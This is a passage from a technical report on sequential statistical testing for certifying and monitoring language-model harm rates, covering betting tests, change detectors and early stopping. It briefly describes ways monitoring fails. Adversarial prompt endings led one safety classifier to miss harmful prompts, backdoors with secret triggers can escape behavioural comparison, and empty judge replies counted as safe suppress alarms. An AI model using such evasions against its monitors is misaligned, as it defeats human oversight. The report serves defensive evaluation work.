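new sum = *L* × (old sum + 1),

new maximum = *L* × (the larger of the old maximum and 1).

Both are e-detectors, meaning that they are never negative and that, if no change has occurred, their expected value whenever the evaluator stops is at most the expected number of responses so far. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum meets this condition because each response adds one new game with 1 unit of wealth, and no game gains wealth on average while the harm rate is at most 1%. If the evaluator raises an alarm when the sum reaches 10,000, the average number of responses before a false alarm, called the average run length, is therefore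 at least 10,000.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for the certificate. The certificate's 5% error level limits the chance of ever making the error to 5%, but a monitor with a limited average run length may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. By the same reasoning as above, the chance of a false alarm within the first *n* responses is at most *n*/10,000, so this bound stays within 5% only for the first 500.

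The usual boundary of 20 would be useless here, because the sum passes it after 27 harmless responses in a row. With the bet on 3%, each harmless response reduces the wealth of the open games by only 2% and adds a new unit. If harmless responses continue, the sum levels off at 48.5. Reaching 10,000 from there takes at least five harmful responses, fairly close together. For a category that stays at 0.1%, false alarms are therefore much rarer than the guarantee requires.

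Shin and colleagues note that an evaluator can still keep a 5% limit for all time by giving each new game a smaller starting stake, so that the stakes never total more than 1. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the safe period. The table compares the options when the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 3%. For the shrinking stakes, game *j* starts with 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)).

| Monitor | Guarantee against false alarms | Delay after 1,000 safe responses | Delay after 10,000 |
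|---|---|---|---|
| One game, boundary 20 | at most a 5% chance ever | 1,690 | 14,900 |
| New games with shrinking stakes, boundary 20 | at most a 5% chance ever | 860 | 1,200 |
| CUSUM, boundary 10,000 | at least 10,000 responses on average | 620 | 620 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, boundary 10,000 | at least 10,000 responses on average | 280 | 280 |

At the same boundary, the Shiryaev–Roberts sum always raises the alarm at least as early as CUSUM, because the sum is never smaller than its largest term, which is the CUSUM statistic. CUSUM has the best worst-case delay if the evaluator knows the harm rates before and after the change and can set the boundary to give exactly the desired run length. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when the boundary can't be set that exactly, for instance because the rate varies before the change.

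Raising the boundary from 10,000 to 1,000,000 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer in the worst case and adds only about 350 responses to the delay.

The choice of bet matters more. The bet on 3% has a break-even rate of about 1.8%. If the harm rate rises only to 1.5%, the wealth in a typical game still shrinks, so the alarm is raised only after an unusual cluster of harmful responses, which takes much longer. As with certification, the remedy is to combine several bets, and Shin and colleagues prove that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. Small rises still take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a different construction and finds that the expected delay varies inversely with the increase in the model's loss.

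An evaluator who counts false alarms per response can monitor twelve categories at once without a correction. Each response enters only one category's games, so it adds at most 1 to the expected total of the twelve sums. If the evaluator raises an alarm when any category's sum reaches 10,000, the first false alarm will take at least 10,000 responses on average, counted across all categories.

### The wait for a rare category

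A delay of 280 responses can mean a long wait for a category that is rare in traffic. Yu and colleagues give self-harm a 0.05% share, and at that rate a service needs 560,000 prompts to collect 280 about self-harm. A service with 100,000 prompts a day would take more than five days to detect the change, even if it judged every response to a self-harm prompt. If it judged one in ten, the wait would be almost two months.

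The evaluator can shorten the wait by regularly sending test prompts in the rare categories. This detects a change in the model, but not a change in what users ask or how they ask it. Monitoring real traffic detects both kinds of change, but more slowly in the rare categories, so a developer has reason to use both methods.

The monitor also needs a judge to assess every response it uses, and an uncorrected judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would set off an alarm through its errors alone. After a real alarm, Xie suggests suspending the old guarantees and rebuilding them under the new conditions, which for a certificate means running a new test.

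### How well monitors detect changes

The evidence is strongest for large changes in a model's behaviour. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) consider a regulator who has certified a model and wants to check that the deployed version still behaves the same way. The regulator sends each prompt to both versions and scores both responses. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the versions differ and bets on the next pair of scores.

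The researchers removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them, producing ten altered versions of each. They compared toxicity scores on up to 2,000 prompts and repeated each comparison 48 times. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect the more altered ones. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

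Harmless-looking updates can also make a model more toxic. Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, and average toxicity rose in all of them. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

Comparing versions is efficient for rare harms because pairs of harmless responses don't reduce the evidence already accumulated. With the best bet, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 3% would take about 175 prompts, each sent to both versions. But the test is sensitive to any difference, so it would eventually also flag a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, even though the certificate would still be true. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance for small differences. They warn that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes the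 model misbehave only after a secret trigger.

Changes in traffic are harder to judge, because normal traffic also varies. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored the scores that four safety classifiers gave to incoming prompts. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with those at the start. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. When it used the latest 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change.

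These were abrupt changes from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, far larger than a rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 3%. In simulations where only some prompts came from the new source, the same monitor detected the change in at least 80% of runs only when that source supplied at least 20% of the prompts. CUSUM reached the same detection rate when the source supplied 4%, though it took about 930 prompts. This agrees with the theory above, since CUSUM accumulates weak evidence over a long period and a sliding window discards it.

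When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a more realistic mixture that included coding, creative writing and long conversations, the sliding-window monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The monitor's boundary came from simulations on narrower traffic, with no guarantee for other conditions. An e-detector for the harm rate doesn't have this weakness, because its false-alarm guarantee still holds when the mix of prompts changes, as long as the harm rate stays at or below 1%.

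A monitor can also miss an attack that makes its classifier score harmful prompts as safe. Leong streamed 22 prompts with computer-generated endings that had this effect on one classifier. The monitor using that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Technical faults can also be mistaken for safety. When Leong limited the replies of three reasoning models to 16 tokens, none returned a valid safety score in 100 attempts, because they reached the limit before answering. A program that treats an empty reply as "safe" would never raise an alarm.

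### Looking for changes nobody expected

The monitors described so far need a score chosen in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that chooses what to measure as data arrive. Before each new text or image, a program uses the earlier data to propose a feature that may have become more common, and bets on it. The bet wins if the feature is more pronounced in the new item than in a set of examples from before the change. In one version, a language model proposes the features as yes-or-no questions.

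They tested this on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and on bird photographs in which yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or white crowns from 30% to 95%. The adaptive monitors generally detected these changes sooner than monitors with a fixed score. They also did so on clinical notes that an AI tool drafted at a university hospital in the 60 days before and after a known update. The questions also helped explain the change by showing that, after the update, clinicians less often had to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary content.

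This method is useful for discovering a new kind of failure, but less useful for checking a 1% threshold. Its false-alarm guarantee is only approximate and improves as the set of earlier examples grows. Thirty examples were enough in the experiments, where the features were common, but if 0.1% of responses are harmful, a set of thirty has a 97% chance of containing none. The estimated normal rate would then be zero, and every later harmful response would count as evidence of a change. To test the harm rate itself, the evaluator can bet against the fixed threshold, which doesn't require estimating a normal rate.

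### When a simple threshold is enough

Some monitors are instead designed to stop a single harmful output while the model is still producing it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a simple rule can match sequential tests at this. A second model scores the output at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed cutoff.

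The researchers set the cutoff using complete outputs that already had safety labels. They chose it so that the scores of safe outputs rarely fell below it at any step, which accounts for checking the scores repeatedly. They compared this simple rule with two sequential tests on mathematical solutions and on two collections of harmful exchanges. The simple rule raised its correct alarms earlier on all three datasets. The sequential tests caught more of the wrong mathematical solutions. One of them also caught the most harmful conversations in a red-teaming collection, while the simple rule caught the most in the other collection.

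The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one collection, where they used a scoring model trained for it, but fewer than 80% in the other, where they used a general safety classifier.

E-detectors are still useful despite this result. A developer can calibrate a simple cutoff on many complete outputs, but traffic never ends, so there are no complete examples of it to collect. The calibration also assumes that future outputs resemble the labelled ones, and a change in traffic undermines that assumption. A developer can use the cutoff to stop individual outputs and an e-detector to notice when harmful ones become more common.

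### What incident reports can add

Users also notice harms that no judge was looking for. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show how to test reports as they arrive. For each group, they test whether its share of the reports exceeds its share of all users by more than a chosen factor. They split the error level among the groups.

They replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States in 2021. With 29 groups defined by age and sex, a factor of 2 and an error level of 10%, their betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected.

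The same test could compare categories of prompts. Suppose it shows that fraud's share of the reports is at least 2.5 times its share of the traffic. That alone doesn't prove that fraud prompts are more dangerous, because their users might report more. But if fraud prompts get at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per harmful response, their harm rate is at least 2.5/1.25 = 2 times the average.

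The assumption about reporting is therefore essential, and the reports can't confirm it. Dai and colleagues examined its effect by simulating different reporting habits with data on 183,000 rejected mortgage applications. They wanted to find groups in which financially healthy applicants were rejected unusually often. With a factor of 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports when healthier applicants reported more often, and after 403 when they reported less often. In both cases, the groups it flagged did have a higher risk, about 1.7 times the average. A stricter factor protects against more uneven reporting but can require many more reports. With a factor of 1.8, the average of 638 rose to more than 16,000.

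Reports of harmful responses can show that one category is worse than the average, but unless the evaluator knows how many harmful responses go unreported, they can't be converted into a harm rate to compare with a 1% threshold. Reports are least useful for detecting deliberate misuse, because someone who asks for help with fraud and gets it has no reason to complain, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

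## When is it justified to stop a safety evaluation early?

A stop is valid if the test's error guarantee still holds afterwards. With a betting test, every stop is valid, whatever the reason for it, but stopping is wise only if further responses would take more resources than they are worth. For example, an evaluator who gives up after ten prompts has stopped validly but has learned almost nothing.

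An early stop can also seem reasonable but leave the evaluator without a guaranteed error rate. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once a Bayesian interval for the model's score is narrow enough. In principle, such an interval doesn't depend on why the evaluator stopped. In simulations, however, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch states that the rule controls the interval's width, not how often it contains the true value. That can be enough to describe a model's ability, but certifying that a model is below a harm threshold requires control of the error rate.

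### When the evaluator finds harm

One harmful response is rarely enough to call a model unsafe, because a category well below the 1% threshold will also produce some. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% in a test of 520 prompts. A single harmful response in that test favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, since a 1% rate should have produced about five.

A severe response can justify stopping an evaluation even when the number of harmful responses does not. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon, the developer may want to withdraw it at once, whatever the wealth in the betting game. Stopping for this reason needs no statistical verdict and does not change the test's error level.

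Once the evaluator reaches an unsafe verdict, testing more prompts can't lead to a certificate for that version. The developer will usually change the model and try again, and the new version needs new prompts and a starting wealth of 1. But each attempt adds another chance of false certification. If ten successive versions all have a category with a harm rate of exactly 1%, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep the total at 5%, the evaluator can give version *j* an error level of 5%/(*j*(*j* + 1)), which sets the boundary at 40 for the first version, 120 for the second and 240 for the third.

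### When every category has passed

The evaluator can stop with a valid certificate once every category has reached a wealth of 20. Whether 20 is the right boundary depends on how much harm a false certificate would do.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that one category has a harm rate of 1%, and that all other categories are at 0.1%. Let *F* be the cost of a false certificate, measured in prompts. At an error level of α, testing takes about 12 × ln(1/α)/0.00674 prompts on average, if we ignore the small difference between testing safe and unsafe models. The expected cost is then at most

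12 × ln(1/α)/0.00674 + 0.1 × α × *F*,

which is lowest when α is about 17,800/*F*.

| Cost of a false certificate, in prompts | Best error level | Average responses per category at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 356,000 | 5% | 445 |
| 1 million | 1.8% | 598 |
| 10 million | 0.18% | 940 |
| 100 million | 0.018% | 1,281 |

If each prompt costs ten cents, including the judging, then 5% is the right error level when a false certificate costs about $36,000. That is a small sum for a model with millions of users, so 5% looks too lenient for most releases. A stricter level adds little expense, because the evaluator needs only about 340 more responses per category when a false certificate costs ten times as much.

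The chance of false certification gets close to α only if the bad category is barely at the threshold. A category with a 5% harm rate would almost never pass. *F* should therefore be the cost of releasing a model that just misses the standard, which may be much less than the cost of a disaster.

Kaur uses a similar comparison to set the required evidence. The evaluator multiplies the current odds that the model is unsafe by how many times worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay, and releases the model if the result is at most 1. If the odds start even and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad, the data must favour safety by 100 to one. For a single category and the fixed bet on 0.1%, this requires 509 clean responses instead of the 332 needed at the 5% error level. With twelve categories that could each be bad independently, the remaining odds add up, so this rule gets stricter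 as categories are added, unlike the 5% error level.

A minimum sample reduces the risk of missing rare but severe responses. Suppose 0.1% of responses in the fraud category are so damaging that seeing one would stop the release. An evaluator who stops after 332 responses has a 28% chance of seeing one, compared with 63% after 1,000. Requiring 1,000 responses in every category can only delay or prevent certificates, so the error level still holds.

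### When the budget runs out

If the money or time runs out before the test reaches either verdict, the result is undecided. Suppose a category has produced one harmful response in 400, which gives the fixed bet a wealth of 3.7. This is some evidence of safety, but a category at the 1% threshold can have up to a 27% chance of reaching that wealth at some point, so the evaluator shouldn't call the category "nearly certified". If its true harm rate is 0.1%, certifying it would take about 250 more responses on average, and the evaluator can use that estimate to request more budget.

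Gao, in *Deadline-Valid Replay*, reports almost the same amount of evidence from a comparison of ways to run a language model under time limits. The leading method varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the required evidence value of 20. The highest value was 3.675, from a comparison in which the two methods differed on only three of 120 prompts. If each such prompt can at most double the evidence, as in a bet at even odds, three can raise it to at most 8. Correcting for all the comparisons would have raised the required value to 1,440. The study measured correct answers before a deadline, not safety, but it shows that one method can be ahead without enough evidence to conclude that it is better.

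Counting an undecided result as a pass would invalidate the guarantee. A category with a harm rate of 2% has a 40% chance of producing at most one harmful response in 100 prompts. With the usual boundaries of 20 and 0.05, a test with that result ends undecided. If that counted as a pass, a developer who expected a bad result could pass by setting a low limit on the number of prompts.

If an evaluation stops undecided, its report should give the number of responses, the number of harmful ones and the current wealth in each category, along with the upper end of the confidence sequence and the reason for stopping. Kaur recommends publishing exact counts whatever the result, and stating whether a trial is a prompt, a response or a whole campaign of attacks. With those figures, another team can continue a betting test from where the first team stopped.

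### What early stopping gives up

An evaluator who issues a certificate as soon as the test allows learns little about how safe the model is. After 332 clean responses, the evaluator knows that the category's harm rate is below 1%, but can't tell whether it is 0.5% or 0.01%.

The share of harmful responses at the stopping point is also a misleading estimate of the true rate. If a category's true rate is 0.1% and the test uses the fixed bet on that rate, about 72% of runs end with no harmful responses, and the observed rate across all runs averages 0.056%. Stopping because of harm biases the estimate upward. If an evaluator stops at the first harmful response in a category with a true rate of 1%, the observed rate averages 4.7%.

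The direction of the bias can depend on how the test ended. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) describes medical trials that can stop halfway if a treatment looks very effective. On average, the trials that stop early overestimate the benefit and those that continue to the end underestimate it. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that the bias among runs that end in a particular way can have the opposite sign to the overall bias.

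The same thing happens if the evaluator tests the category with a 0.1% harm rate and a limit of 717 responses. The runs that end in certification have an average observed rate of 0.035%, while every undecided run has an observed rate of at least 0.28%. Someone who compared a certified category with an undecided one could conclude that the undecided one was eight times as dangerous, although both have the same harm rate.

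Choosing categories adaptively adds another bias. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that averages tend to be too low if the sampling favours whatever has looked highest so far. A category that starts with a lucky run of harmless responses gets fewer further prompts, so its low rate goes uncorrected. An evaluator who concentrates on the categories that have looked most harmful will therefore tend to underestimate harm rates. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) points out that the stopping rule can push the averages the other way, so the evaluator can't assume the direction of the combined bias.

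Nie and colleagues propose a way to reduce the bias, but reporting the confidence sequence is simpler for a certificate. Its coverage holds at any stopping time, so it supports the claim that the harm rate is below 1%, though not that it is 0%.

Early stopping also leaves few failures to study. Certifying twelve categories at 0.1% takes about 5,340 prompts and produces about five harmful responses, which is too few to show what kinds of failure the model has. After an unsafe verdict, the evaluator may have many examples from one category and almost none from the others. A developer who wants to repair the model therefore has good reason to keep testing after the verdict.

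Rare events are easy to misjudge in short tests. In an experiment with synthetic data, Pilditch ran the precision rule on a model that succeeded 0.65% of the time. Without its safeguard, which multiplies the interval's width by five when performance is very low, the rule stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the safeguard, the test ran for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%.

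### How medical trials stop

Medical trials have dealt with this problem for decades. In the United States, an independent committee often reviews the results while a trial is running and advises whether to continue. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, distinguishes three grounds for stopping early:

- **Harm:** the treatment credibly raises the risk of a serious adverse outcome. Committees usually need less proof for this than for benefit.
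- **Benefit:** the evidence is compelling and the risk of a false positive is acceptably low.
- **Futility:** the trial is very unlikely to succeed even if it runs to the end. The main worry is abandoning a treatment that works.

A certificate corresponds to stopping for benefit, because it supports releasing the product. The medical practice suggests demanding less evidence for an unsafe verdict than for a certificate. A wrong unsafe verdict causes delay and extra work, which is usually a smaller loss than a false certificate. If the evaluator accepts a 20% risk of wrongly calling a model unsafe, the boundary for that verdict falls from 20 to 5. This lowers the minimum average number of responses for a category at 3% from 228 to 122, once the evaluator knows which category to test.

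The FDA makes an exception when a treatment also seems to be working. The committee may then need a more precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit. A developer could have a similar reason to continue if a model is very useful and only slightly above the threshold.

The case for stopping early is weaker in a safety evaluation than in a clinical trial. Continuing a trial can expose patients to a harmful drug or keep them on an inferior one. Test prompts normally expose nobody to harm, so stopping early mostly saves money and time. In medicine, stopping early for benefit also has recognised drawbacks. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline by drug regulators and industry, warns that trials which adapt to their results can exaggerate a treatment's effect and may provide less information about its safety.

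The two kinds of trial monitoring also use their error allowance at different times. *Sequential Testing Working Group Report* (Cook, Tiwari and colleagues, 2011), a study for the FDA, notes that monitoring for side effects usually uses a flat boundary, which makes early alarms easier. Trials of effectiveness commonly use O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which save most of the allowance for the end. For a safety certificate, O'Brien–Fleming boundaries have the advantage that a model rarely passes before the evaluator has seen a good deal of its behavior.

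### How much early stopping has saved

The largest reported savings come from tests of ability. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied a sequential method to results for 206 models that interpret images and text. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 percentage points either way reduced the testing needed by 80%. Narrowing the margin to 1.5 points required about half of the data.

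The test usually skipped at least 60% of the benchmark when two models were more than 2 points apart. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, it typically used the whole benchmark without finding a significant difference.

The 80% saving in data may not carry over to safety certificates, because an observed harm rate of 0.5%, give or take 2.5 points, doesn't show whether a category is below 1%. The method also assumes roughly normal data, and Cook and colleagues warn that such approximations fail when events are rare and the data are checked often. In the experiment closest to certification, Arviv and colleagues discarded models as soon as they were clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. This took 30% of the data, compared with 50% without the cutoff. Most of those models were probably far from the cutoff, which makes such decisions easy.

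Pilditch reports that stopping early shortened nine tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing by 57% to 97%, from about 2,000 planned trials each. The scores differed from those of the full tests by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. A difference of 2.2 points hardly matters for a writing score, but in a safety test it would be more than twice the threshold. None of the nine scores was low enough to activate the safeguard for rare events.

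Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, found that certified early stopping saved no samples. The study repeatedly asked a model the same question and tried to stop once the model's most common answer was certain. With a 5% error level, the certified rule needs at least 53 samples, even if all the answers agree, so it never triggered within the budget of 20. Another rule can stop after nine samples, but it lacks the guarantee. The study measured the consistency and correctness of answers, not harm.

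Mouzouni's conclusion that certified stopping saves nothing at such budgets holds only for this rule. An answer that isn't the most common one has a probability of at most 50%, so the evaluator can note the first answer and bet at even odds that each later one will match it. Staking 90% of the money each time multiplies it by 1.9 for each match, and five matches bring it to about 25 times the starting amount. Six identical answers would then be enough to stop, with the same 5% error level.

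*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does measure safety, by sending the same prompts many times. Its estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and it suggests stopping when they do. But a stable estimate can be badly wrong if harm is rare. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response has a 61% chance of producing none in 50 attempts, in which case the estimate would stay at zero throughout. At 95% confidence, 50 harmless responses are compatible with a harm rate of up to 5.8%.

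So none of these studies measured how much early stopping saves when certifying safety. The best available figure is still the calculation for the running example, in which, for a very safe category, the sequential test needs about 30% fewer responses than a fixed test.

### Harms too rare for any feasible benchmark

For some harms, a threshold of 1% is far too high. If a response could help someone cause mass casualties, even one in a million may be too many. Kaur calculates how low a harm rate a benchmark can address if it can have at most 100,000 prompts. The answer is about 1.4 in 100,000, on four assumptions:

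- the trials are approximately independent;
- no response is harmful;
- the alternative is a model with half the harm rate;
- the result only has to shift the odds towards the safer model by a factor of two.

With *N* prompts, a required shift of τ and a safer rate that is *r* times the higher one, the limit is approximately

−ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*)) = 0.693 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 0.000014.

This is a very weak standard, because a model with a harm rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would still produce 100,000 clean responses 25% of the time. At an error level of 5%, that many clean responses can only rule out harm rates above about 3 in 100,000. If the evaluator divides the prompts evenly among twelve categories, each gets about 8,330, and the limit for each category rises to about 36 in 100,000.

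The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean responses needed. The shifts again compare the stated rate with half that rate.

| Harm rate | Twofold shift in the odds | False certification below 5% | Hundredfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

Every valid stopping rule needs at least 299 responses to certify a 1% threshold and at least 299,572 to certify 0.001%, because each harmless response provides only limited evidence. A sequential test can still use fewer prompts than a fixed test that allows for some harmful responses.

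The evaluator would need more informative trials instead. Kaur gives the example of an expert attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, and three shift them by a factor of more than 700. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failures shift the odds by a factor of only about 7.6. The evaluator must know both success rates, and measuring the rate for unsafe models requires a reference model known to be unsafe. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

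Looking inside the model can prove that its probability of a harmful response is above the threshold, but not that it is below. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* calculates a lower limit on this probability by adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found so far. The responses not yet explored could also be harmful, so the true probability could be higher.

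Drug regulators face the same limit. According to Cook and colleagues, trials before approval are generally too small to detect rare side effects systematically, so US agencies also monitor health records after approval. For AI models, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in categories below the limit and use other kinds of evidence.

### What to fix before the first prompt

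Kaur recommends publishing the categories, target harm rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before any decision about deployment. For the certificate, the evaluator should fix:

- the model version, system prompt and settings;
- the list of categories and the way to draw prompts for each;
- what counts as one trial, such as a response or a conversation;
- the judge, the definition of harm and the cutoff;
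- the threshold and the error level, including how to divide the error level among later versions of the model;
- any minimum sample, and any kind of response that ends the test by itself;
- what happens to the release if the result is undecided.

During a betting test, the evaluator can also choose the next category and the size of the next bet based on the results so far, give up on a category, or add a new one. The evaluator can cut the budget, or increase it because the results look promising. A group-sequential test allows fewer changes, because its error level depends on the planned looks at the data.

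ICH generally recommends methods that stay valid when a trial departs from its planned rule. In its example, a trial plans to select the more effective of two doses, but an unexpected side effect can make the other one preferable. Likewise, an evaluator who planned to stop at a wealth of 20 can continue because one of the harmful responses looks unusually serious. But if the evaluator replaces the judge or rewrites the definition of harm after seeing that response, the affected categories have to start again with new prompts.
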